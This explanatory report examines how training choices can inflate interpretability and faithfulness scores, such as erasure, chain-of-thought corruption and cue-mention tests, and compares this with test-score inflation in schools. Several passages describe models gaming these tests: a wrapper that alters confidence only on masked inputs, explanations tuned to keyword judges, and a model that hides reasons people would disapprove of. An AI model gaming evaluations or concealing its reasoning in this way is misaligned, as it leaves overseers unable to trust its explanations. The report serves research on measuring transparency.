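# How training choices can inflate interpretability scores without making models more transparent

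## What interpretability scores measure

Interpretability is the study of why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. Neural networks are hard to explain because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are right, and those numbers mean little to a person reading them. Researchers therefore work with several kinds of explanation. A feature-importance explanation ranks the parts of an input, such as the words of a review, by how much they affected the output. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Researchers can also ask a model to explain its output afterwards in ordinary prose.

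An interpretability score measures how well people can learn from such an explanation, or from a model's internals, why the model behaves as it does. Most scores come from a perturbation, in which the tester deliberately changes a word, a reasoning step or an internal activation and observes the effect on the output. People usually want to know about something broader, the model's transparency, which is how far they can learn the true causes of its behaviour across the situations that matter, including those nobody tested. Training a model with the same kind of perturbation that the test uses may change its score without making it more or less transparent.

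### Faithfulness

Most interpretability scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the reason is the model's own. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst case in that situation.

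Explanations that help users don't necessarily show how a model makes decisions either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because they look more plausible when the model is right, but they would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

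Researchers usually have no known correct answer against which to check an explanation's faithfulness. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if they already knew what mattered to a model, they would have no need to estimate it. For the same reason, people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations or write correct ones for a model to imitate. Artificial tasks in which researchers plant the true cause are an exception, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) caution in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so findings from planted causes do not carry over to the models and data people care about. Outside such tasks, a score is a proxy that measures something that should go along with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation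 will be perfectly faithful, since explaining means leaving things out, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

### Three families of test

Erasure tests remove parts of the input. Suppose a model classes a film review as positive and the explanation picks out the word "great". The tester deletes "great" and runs the model again. If the word mattered, the model's confidence in "positive" should fall. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a widely used benchmark built around such tests, with seven datasets of texts and questions. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, the tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. A review that contains both "great" and "superb" violates this assumption, because the model can still use one word when the other is deleted.

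Corruption tests alter a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model a word problem about a fictional population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. It multiplied the two percentages, got 7.2% and chose option D. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%, so the written steps influenced the answer. Other versions of the test cut the reasoning short, reword it or replace it with rows of dots.

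The chain of thought changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The low rate on science questions suggests that the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasons. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof of faithfulness.

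Cue tests add something to the prompt that should sway the answer. One cue in *Lie to Me* (2026) is a sentence saying that an expert Stanford professor in the subject believes a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. The score is the share of swayed cases in which it does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025.

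Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 swayed answers and got results that differed by up to about 13 points. A keyword search gave 74.4%, keywords backed up by language-model judges gave 82.6%, and a stricter judge, which asked whether the cue mattered in the reasoning, gave 69.7%.

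Researchers also disagree about what a mention proves. Barez and colleagues accept a low mention rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but a high one does not show that the other steps had any effect, or that the model named every important cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the first point, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) describe a loophole in a related test, which inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation always passes. Their version measures the correlation between mentioning a word and being affected by it, so a model gets no credit for mentioning every word.

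### Simulatability

Another approach measures an explanation's simulatability, which is how well it lets an observer predict what the model will do on new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) divides this into whether the explanation applies beyond the case it was given for and whether the predictions people draw from it are correct.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate the idea with two patients whose records differ only in age. A model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, so age evidently mattered, and a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it. An observer who read that explanation would have a better chance of seeing the switch coming. The observers in their experiments are other language models, which make each prediction once without the explanation and once with it:

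simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne and colleagues then divide the gain by the room for improvement, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. If observers were right 80% of the time without it and 86% with it, the gain would be 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. Across 18 recent models, the actual figures ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

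Simulatability is the closest of these measures to transparency because it concerns inputs beyond the one explained. It is still a proxy, since the result depends on which new inputs the tester picks and who makes the predictions.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two erasure scores recur throughout the literature. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in its original answer when it sees the full input x, and e for the words the explanation picks out. Then:

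comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when the explanation's words go. Sufficiency shows how well its confidence survives on those words alone.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that reads "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. Removing the explanation's words lowers its confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The maximum would be 0.7, if confidence fell to zero. Suppose we extend the example so that the model is 0.65 confident when it sees only the explanation's words. Sufficiency is then 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05, which is a good result because the loss is small.

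Papers differ on the sign of sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues define it as f(x) − f(e), so the same case scores +0.05 and lower is better. Hsia and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher is better for both scores, and this report uses their definition from here on.

Neither number means much without a comparison. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues averaged comprehensiveness over several amounts of deleted text. Rankings from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on many altered copies of an input, scored 0.187, while random rankings scored 0.058. Deleting arbitrary words also lowers the model's confidence somewhat, so only the amount by which a score exceeds the random score is evidence for the explanation.

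### Unfamiliar inputs

A review with some words masked is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on whole texts, meaning it is unlike the inputs the model learned from. The model's output may therefore reflect the unfamiliar gaps more than the words that remain. Madsen and colleagues note that even language models trained to fill in blanks usually see only 12% or 15% of words masked, while erasure tests mask anywhere from none to all of them.

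Hooker and colleagues measured the size of the problem with an image classifier that labeled 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels blanked out reached 63.5%. The first network's drop in accuracy therefore did not prove that the missing pixels were essential. Most of the information was still in the images, but that network could not use it in that form.

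They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the supposedly important features, so the worst possible explanation looked like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. However, retraining produces a different network from the one whose behaviour needed explaining.

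Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls after words are removed, the removal clearly caused the fall, but people wrongly take the fall to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model learns from a dictionary whether single words are positive or negative. If a word is then replaced with a blank marker, which the dictionary doesn't contain, the model's answer depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Those accidents then affect every explanation score that uses the answer.

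This argument seems to avoid the retraining problem, and it explains more of what goes wrong, because it applies to the same model being tested.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that a current language model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, or may refuse to answer because the text looks odd. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, replaced text with the word "REDACTED" and could not entirely rule out that the replacement itself disturbed the models. Barez and colleagues warn of the same problem with chains of thought, because an edited chain may be one the model would never have written. Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing real records that differ in at most two features instead of inventing inputs.

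### Three readings of a higher score

Suppose further training raises the film-review model's comprehensiveness on the same review from 0.3 to 0.5. Its confidence on the full text is still 0.7, but its confidence on the stripped text has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2.

The model may have become more transparent. Perhaps it used to treat any mention of acting as a good sign, which its explanation left out, and now bases its verdict on the words the explanation names. If so, people who read its explanations should also get better at predicting its verdicts on other reviews. Training does not reliably improve such predictions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training models to explain their behaviour produced explanations that helped weak observers predict what the models would do but misled strong ones.

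Alternatively, the training may have made the measurement more accurate. In that case, the model treats ordinary reviews exactly as before, but its reaction to gaps in the text is no longer an accident of training. The old score of 0.3 understated a dependence the model already had, and 0.5 is closer to the true value. Hase and colleagues recommend training on randomly masked copies of the data for this reason. A more accurate measurement can just as well lower a score, as it often did in their experiments, so a lower score after such training is not evidence that the model became harder to understand.

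A score may also be inflated, meaning that it has risen more than the transparency it is supposed to measure. For example, a model could learn to become less confident whenever words are missing from a text, regardless of which words they are. This would raise its comprehensiveness score without revealing anything more about how it processes a normal review. Hsia and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, using a wrapper that detects inputs with words removed and changes the model's confidence only on those inputs.

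More than one of these can be true of the same model. Training on reviews with words blanked out can lead to repair or inflation, and the 0.5 looks the same in every case.

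## How preparing for a test can inflate its score

Schools face the same problem with exam results. When scores rise, students may have learned more or got used to the exam's format, or their teachers may have trained them to pass that particular exam. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed a way to separate real gains from inflated ones. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) restated this method in a form that applies fairly well to interpretability.

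### What a test samples

The framework treats a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for anything that affects the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Solving linear equations is one element, and skill with multiple-choice questions is another. If π₁ to πₙ stand for a student's performance on each element, then:

score = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

effective test weight of element i = ∂(score) / ∂πᵢ

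The second line is a partial derivative. It gives the rate at which the score changes as performance on one element improves and everything else stays the same. Suppose two of an exam's 20 equally weighted questions need coordinate geometry, and both performance and score run from 0 to 1. Coordinate geometry then has a test weight of 0.1. The framework also allows for more complicated scoring, and weights can differ from what the designers intended. One of the two researchers examined a test in which coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because many algebra questions happened to use it.

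The target of inference is the broad quality people want to infer from the score, such as a student's grasp of tenth-grade mathematics. Each element's inference weight is its importance to that target. People rarely spell these weights out in full, and Koretz and Béguin doubt that anyone can readily express them mathematically.

Comparing the two kinds of weight sorts the elements into three sets:

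- Tested elements matter to the target and affect the score, though not always to the same degree.
- Implicit elements matter to the target but do not appear on the test. A broad subject always has a great many of them, even if the exam covers every topic in the syllabus, because each topic can come up in many forms.
- Irrelevant elements affect the score but have an inference weight of zero. For example, a test writer might always draw lines that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, which gives an advantage to students who have practised on just such lines.

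### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz (2008) writes in *Measuring Up* that better teaching, more teaching time and harder work produce more learning, as long as schools don't take them to excess. Other kinds of test preparation, such as reallocation and coaching, can produce real gains, inflated scores or both.

Reallocation means moving effort towards the material on the test. If an exam shows that students are weak at basic equations, their teachers should probably spend more time on equations. Scores become inflated when the material that loses time is also important to what the test is meant to measure. The students know the tested material as well as their scores suggest, but the scores have become a poor guide to what else they know. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching lessons and exams to official standards does not remove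 this risk, because the exam still covers only part of what the standards describe.

Coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the target. Koretz and Béguin cite a commercial guide to the tenth-grade exam in Massachusetts. The guide told students to learn that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the exam often used that rule. They would call this substantive coaching unless the rule mattered enough to have an inference weight of its own. The rule is real geometry, but the exam could have used many related facts instead.

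The guide also noted that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who has memorised these ratios can find that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a long side of 10 without knowing the theorem, but the trick fails if the short sides are 4 and 5. This is non-substantive coaching, since whole-number answers have nothing to do with geometry. Both kinds of coaching make the score misleading even about the tested material, whereas reallocation makes it misleading only about untested material. In practice, the boundary between coaching and reallocation can be vague.

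A little coaching can also make a score more accurate. Koretz gives the example of young children who have never filled in a machine-read answer sheet. Without practice, some would lose marks because they don't know how to use the sheet. A few minutes of practice raises their scores without teaching them any of the subject. This fits the literal definition of inflation, because the scores rise more than the children's knowledge. But the new scores are more accurate, so it makes more sense to call the change a repair. Training a model on masked text can make its score more accurate in the same way.

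### Why a good sample stops working

Koretz imagines an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with 40 words. The applicants know far more words than that, but a well-chosen 40 would rank them reasonably well. In an interview with Education Week (2008), he compared such sampling to a political poll. If someone taught every applicant the 40 words on the way in, most would get high scores whatever their vocabulary. Those who listened would outscore those who know more words, even though the test itself had no flaw.

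The 40 words worked at first because people who knew them tended to know other words too. Koretz and Béguin observe that students who do well on one part of a school subject generally do well on the others, so leaving material out of a low-stakes exam mainly makes the results somewhat less precise. When teachers are under pressure to raise scores, performance can improve on the tested material alone, and a gain there no longer predicts a gain elsewhere. For this reason, Ho and Polikoff (2025) consider evidence of a test's validity inadequate for accountability if researchers gathered it when little depended on the results (*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*).

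Teachers can prepare students in this way only if they can predict the exam. Koretz and Béguin see predictable repetition as the core of the problem. New questions often closely resemble old ones, sometimes because exam writers lack time, money or imagination. Some repetition is deliberate because similar questions make scores easier to compare from year to year. For that reason, and because of the work involved, Koretz and Béguin think making a whole exam unpredictable is impractical. They suggest mixing in some less predictable audit questions instead.

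### Applying the framework to interpretability

In interpretability, an element is how well an explanation reflects the model's response to one kind of change in one kind of input. For the film-review model, someone might delete a word that the explanation names, swap it for another, reword the sentence around it or change a fact about the film. All four matter to transparency, but comprehensiveness tests only deletion, so the other three are implicit elements. The model's reaction to the symbol that marks a deleted word is an irrelevant element, because it affects the score but ordinary reviews don't contain that symbol. Inference weights are even vaguer here than in schools, which have official standards and exam blueprints.

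Perturbation tests also tend to be repetitive. An erasure test may use the same gap symbol and delete the same amounts of text every time. A cue test may reuse a handful of cues, such as the Stanford professor's opinion, and judge every answer by the same rules. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that models trained on tests of this general type could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs in their explanations. Such explanations could score well without being reliably faithful. The paper also describes the more worrying possibility that, if developers train for human approval at the same time, a model could explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

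Training works like reallocation when an explanation really does get better at reflecting the effects of deletion, while its accuracy for other changes stays the same or falls. Substantive coaching would be training a model to admit the influence of Stanford professors when the goal is to measure whether it admits being swayed by anything. Its admissions would be true, but which university the professors come from is too fine a detail to matter. Non-substantive coaching would be training the model to lose confidence whenever the gap symbol appears, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper did, or to use the words that a keyword search looks for.

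### A worked example

Suppose the four kinds of change above matter equally, so each has an inference weight of 0.25. The test covers only deletion, which therefore has a test weight of 1. For each kind, a number from 0 to 1 describes how well the explanation reflects the model's response. All four start at 0.3, and after training the test score is 0.7. The table compares some invented cases:

| What training changed | True value for deletion | True value for each other kind | Target | Score | Inflation |
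|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| All four kinds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Deletion only | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Deletion, at the others' expense | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Only the reaction to gap symbols | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If only deletion improves, the target is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.4. The score rises by 0.4 and the target by 0.1, so the inflation is 0.3. If the other kinds get worse, the target can fall even though the score rises. In the last row, coaching produced the whole gain. If a repair had produced it, the true value for deletion would have been 0.7 all along.

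### The transfer ratio

Nobody can observe the true values in that table, but researchers can give the model an audit test, which is a second test of the same target that the training did not aim at. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

transfer ratio = gain on the audit test / gain on the trained test

A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, and 0 means none did. Suppose only the deletion score improved, by 0.4. An audit covering the other three kinds of change would give 0 / 0.4 = 0, while one covering all four would give 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The ratio therefore depends on how much the two tests overlap.

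The ratio is also unstable when the trained gain is small. If the audit gain is 0.03, a trained gain of 0.04 gives a ratio of 0.75, but a trained gain of 0.01 gives a ratio of 3. Measurement error could easily change the trained gain by that much. Gains are often noisy even in large testing programmes. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min compared two-year changes on American state exams with changes on a national test. They estimated the reliability of those changes (the share of their variation that was real) at 0.45 for the national test and between 0.49 and 0.61 for the state exams.

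A low ratio may only mean that the two tests measure different things. Even after allowing for noise, the correlation between state and national changes was between 0.74 and 0.83. Differences in content or inflation that varied from state to state could explain why it was not higher. A repair can also produce a low ratio. If training only stops gaps from confusing the film-review model, its comprehensiveness may rise while an audit using ordinary reviews correctly shows no change. A high ratio can also mislead, because coaching may raise both scores if the audit test shares the trained test's incidental features.

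Both gains need to be on a comparable scale. A fall in confidence, for example, is not directly comparable with the share of answers that mention a cue. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a related measure, faithfulness gain transfer, which is the change in one faithfulness score after training on another. This avoids dividing by a small number but does not show how much of the trained gain carried over. An audit gain of 0.05 would be impressive after a trained gain of 0.06 but disappointing after one of 0.5.

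### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In 1979 the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number, and the more it distorts what it is meant to monitor. Koretz and Béguin treat score inflation in schools as an instance of Campbell's law. They add that holding schools accountable for their results can still do more good than harm.

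Goodhart's law is a similar idea from economics. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports early evidence of this in a public ranking of question-answering systems, where scores for the systems' explanations became less informative the more people used them. The scores were based on comparisons with human-written answer keys, so the finding is not directly about faithfulness.

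Neither law specifies when optimising a measure stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this with a simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the error between them. They imagine choosing the candidates with the highest M and ask what happens to G as the choice becomes more selective. The result depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If G has an upper limit and the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, G improves at first and then levels off. Further selection is then useless, which they call weak Goodhart. If large errors are more common and follow a power law, G rises and then falls. Further selection is then harmful, which they call strong Goodhart. At the extreme, nearly every selected candidate was chosen because of a huge error. Since errors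 in this model are unrelated to the goal, those candidates are no better than average. If very high values of G are more common than very large errors, M remains a good guide to G.

Selecting for a high score on a measure can do harm even if the measure and the goal were strongly correlated beforehand. As a rough guide for errors with a power-law distribution, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14%. They also simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was and had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best score on the goal was 56,539.

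Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero among the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising. Scores can still be inflated. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1 and an independent error has a variance of 0.25, each extra point on the measure brings on average 0.8 points of the goal and 0.2 points of error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider errors that tend to be larger when the goal is lower. In their example, stronger selection pushes the goal towards its minimum, and the goal falls faster when very large errors are rarer.

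The effect of optimising for a proxy also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy carrying little information about the true goal can improve results if the system pursuing it is limited enough. With nearly all such proxies, a sufficiently capable system would cause a catastrophe.

These results don't establish which case applies to interpretability scores. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the model's original confidence, so its errors are limited and theorems about extremely large errors do not apply directly. The case where error depends on the goal seems more relevant. If the models that are hardest to understand also have the scores that are easiest to inflate, choosing the highest score will tend to favour those models.

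### Where the school analogy is weak

In a school, someone has to notice a pattern in the exam before anyone can exploit it. A model can pick up a pattern that neither its developers nor the test's designers noticed, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the training objective. Campbell was writing about pressure on people, but a researcher who masks words only to repair a measurement may inflate it without meaning to. Koretz and Béguin advise exam designers to read test-preparation books to find out which patterns teachers exploit. The nearest equivalent for a model is to compare its training data with the test.

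Reallocation also works differently in model training than in schools, where the day has a fixed number of hours and more time on one topic leaves less for another. Developers can add masked reviews to the training data without taking anything out, so the model's handling of untested kinds of change need not get worse and may even improve.

Teaching students mathematics changes what they know but not mathematics itself, whereas training a model can change its explanations, the behaviour they describe, or both. An explanation can therefore become more faithful with the same wording if the behaviour changes to match it.

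Models are easier to audit than students in some respects. Koretz and Béguin list as a drawback of separate audit tests that students may not try hard on a test without consequences. Students may also learn from each test they take. A model's weights normally stay fixed during testing, so researchers can give the same model any number of tests. Unlike schools, researchers can also train a second copy on the same data without the test's perturbations and compare the two.

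## Evidence from schools on coaching, second tests and audit questions

In 1987 a large, poor urban school district in the United States replaced the exam it used to judge its schools. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used the change to look for score inflation. In 1990 they gave the old exam to a sample of students whose teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them for it.

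### A district that changed its exam

The district bought ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers. It used one, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986 and a competitor, Test B, from 1987. Koretz (1996) adds in *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* that the district published every school's median score and that teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. The researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in randomly chosen classrooms at 36 schools.

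Both tests report grade equivalents, in which the whole number is the grade and the decimal is the month of a ten-month school year. A score of 3.7 is the national median for the seventh month of third grade, about when the district tested its students.

In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The published median fell to 3.7 when Test B came in and recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But the 1990 median on Test C was only 3.83, about four months of mathematics below the 1986 result on the same exam. Koretz puts the fall at 17 percentile points, from the 65th national percentile to the 48th.

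Preparation had probably raised the 1986 score on Test C as well, so dividing the change on Test C by the change on Test B would not give a proper transfer ratio (the gain on the audit test divided by the gain on the trained test). Two other results allow a rough estimate. The median on Test B was 3.7 in 1987, when teachers did not yet know the test. The median on Test C was also 3.7 in 1990, when teachers had stopped preparing students for it, after the researchers converted the score to more recent national norms. These results suggest an audit gain of about zero against a gain of 0.6 on Test B, and therefore a transfer ratio of about zero. The estimate assumes that the two publishers' scales match, which is only approximately true.

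Reading scores followed a different pattern, with the median falling from 3.8 to 3.0 when the exam changed and reaching only 3.1 by 1990. A transfer ratio would mean little here because its denominator would be a gain of only one month. Reading scores on Test C also fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, to 3.4. After conversion to newer norms, however, the median school did slightly better on Test C than on Test B. The 1986 reading scores may well have been inflated, but this comparison gives little sign that the 1990 scores were.

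Schools also varied widely around these medians. In mathematics, one school scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B in 1990, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. The fall on Test C was almost unrelated to a school's share of minority students or of students receiving free lunches, although the researchers had expected more inflation among low-scoring minority students. A changing population could not explain the overall fall either, since the average school's share of minority students had hardly changed.

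About 750 students took both tests in 1990. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary and 4 in reading. The full study covered two grades in each of two districts, and Koretz reports serious inflation in most cases but not all.

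### Motivation, difficulty and content

To check whether children had tried less hard on tests without consequences, the researchers gave more than 130 students a parallel form of Test B, which has different questions but should produce the same scores. Their scores were within one academic month, or two percentile points, of the official ones. Poor motivation, or having been taught the exact questions on the official form, would have made scores on the parallel form lower.

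The researchers partly acknowledge a weakness in this check. The students had taken the official exam a few weeks earlier, and that practice may have offset a lack of effort. Practice on Test B would probably help more with its parallel form than with a different test, so low motivation could still explain some of the gap on other tests.

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, finds the result suspicious for another reason. Motivation has a large effect in most experiments that isolate it, so if the official exam really had high stakes, students should have done worse without them, yet they did just as well. He notes that the study describes the testing programme only as "perceived as high-stakes". But the pressure that Koretz describes fell on teachers, and eight-year-olds had no obvious reason to try harder to raise their school's median.

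A second test can also miss inflation if it is too similar to the first. Students did equally well on the parallel form, which had new questions of the familiar kind, so an audit that changed only the questions would not have detected the inflation. For the film-review model, a parallel form would be a new batch of reviews with words masked in the same way.

A less familiar test may simply be harder. The researchers wrote an alternative to Test B that covered the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. They expected lower scores on it for reasons unrelated to coaching, so they calibrated it in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high stakes but a different exam. Even on the adjusted scale, students scored 7 academic months and 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the alternative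 than on Test B. In reading, the gap was 3 months and 7 points.

Phelps mainly objects that there is no reason to expect separate tests of a subject to agree. He compared what four states expected young children to learn about data and probability. North Carolina expected third-graders to work out permutations and combinations of up to three items, while Arizona expected them to locate points on a grid using ordered pairs. He asks why a third-grader in Tennessee should do as well on Arizona's exam as on Tennessee's. The Nonpartisan Education Review makes a similar complaint about a later comparison of Texas's state exam with a commercial test. The researchers had relied on an earlier comparison of the two tests' content, which used a different grade and an older Texas exam, and even there shared standards accounted for only 61% of the questions.

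An example from Koretz supports this objection. When American scores were falling in the 1960s and 1970s, the same students in Iowa took one mathematics test in eighth grade and another in ninth. Scores fell by nearly half a standard deviation on the first test and by about a quarter on the second. Anyone using the second test to audit the first would have calculated a transfer ratio of about 0.5, even though schools had much less reason to coach at the time. A ratio well below 1 is therefore weak evidence of inflation unless scores on the two tests have moved together in the past.

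Different content cannot directly explain the fall on Test C, because the exam was the same in both years. Phelps replies that textbooks, teachers and curricula all change over four years. If that happened, the two sides disagree about what people want to infer from the scores. Phelps suspects that most parents would be satisfied with any coherent mathematics curriculum, in which case replacing Test C's topics with Test B's loses nothing. Koretz and colleagues assume that the public cares about mathematics more broadly. The results on the alternative test are harder to explain away on either view, because the researchers built that test to match Test B's content and the district's curriculum.

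Koretz and Béguin describe a similar dispute among officials. In 2001 a panel advising the board of the country's national assessment concluded that any growth on that assessment should be enough to confirm growth on a state's exam. The panel considered a discrepancy worrying only if differences between the tests, including their format, could not explain it. Koretz and Béguin object that format is usually irrelevant to what people want to know. The gains were supposed to be in mathematics, so if they disappear when the format changes, the new format does not excuse the discrepancy.

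Phelps also complains that the researchers never named the district or the tests, so nobody can repeat the study or compare the tests' content. The researchers had promised confidentiality because taking part was politically risky, and another district withdrew for that reason weeks before testing. That explains why they didn't name the district, but outsiders still can't judge how well the tests' content matched.

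### Comparisons with the national assessment

Other studies compare official exams with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of students. According to Koretz, schools would have found it difficult to teach to this test, at least in its earlier years. Each student answers a random part of a large pool of questions, and the organisers replace many questions each time and publish only those they will not use again. Until the 1990s they also reported no results for individual states, so nobody had much to gain from coaching. Over several two-year cycles, scores on this test improved substantially less than scores on many state and local exams.

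*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the state's rapidly rising reading and mathematics scores against the national assessment. Texas fourth-graders improved significantly more in mathematics on the national test than students elsewhere, but less than they did on the state's own exam, so the transfer ratio was between 0 and 1.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts this paper with an earlier one from the same research organisation, which had praised Texas's progress on the national assessment. According to the article, the later paper found small national gains, similar to those in the rest of the country, alongside "soaring" scores on the state exam. The two findings conflict less than the headline suggests, at least for fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas could have made real progress while scores on its own exam overstated it.

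Kentucky tried to avoid the problem by changing the kind of test. Many reformers argued that essays and practical tasks were worth teaching to, so coaching for them would be good teaching. Scores on the new exams rose quickly. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, asked teachers why. The teachers reported making broad changes to their teaching as well as drilling for the exam, but they attributed the first gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Teachers cannot measure inflation, but their answers are more believable because they had every reason to claim that their students had learned more.

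The pattern appears well beyond these two states. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, reviews research in which scores rose on an exam used to judge educators while scores on a low-stakes test of the same subject rose much more slowly or not at all. His examples include Koretz and Barron's 1998 study of Kentucky, Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago and a teacher-incentive trial in Kenya by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010). The Kenyan trial is especially useful because the researchers assigned schools to the incentives at random, so the two groups of schools were unlikely to differ from the start. Neal accepts that the pattern is not definitive proof of inflation, because the two tests never have identical content, but he finds many of the results difficult to explain without inflation.

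Gains sometimes carry over to tests that schools are not preparing for. Phelps cites several studies that used the national assessment or an international one as the low-stakes test. In one by Fredericksen, nine-year-olds in states with high-stakes testing gained 7.9 points on the national assessment between 1978 and 1986, on a scale of 0 to 500. Thirteen-year-olds gained 3.1 points and seventeen-year-olds 0.6. Winfield found that eighth-graders in schools with minimum-competency tests scored higher in reading than similar students elsewhere, by about 8 points for white students and 10 points for black students. She found no advantage in fourth grade.

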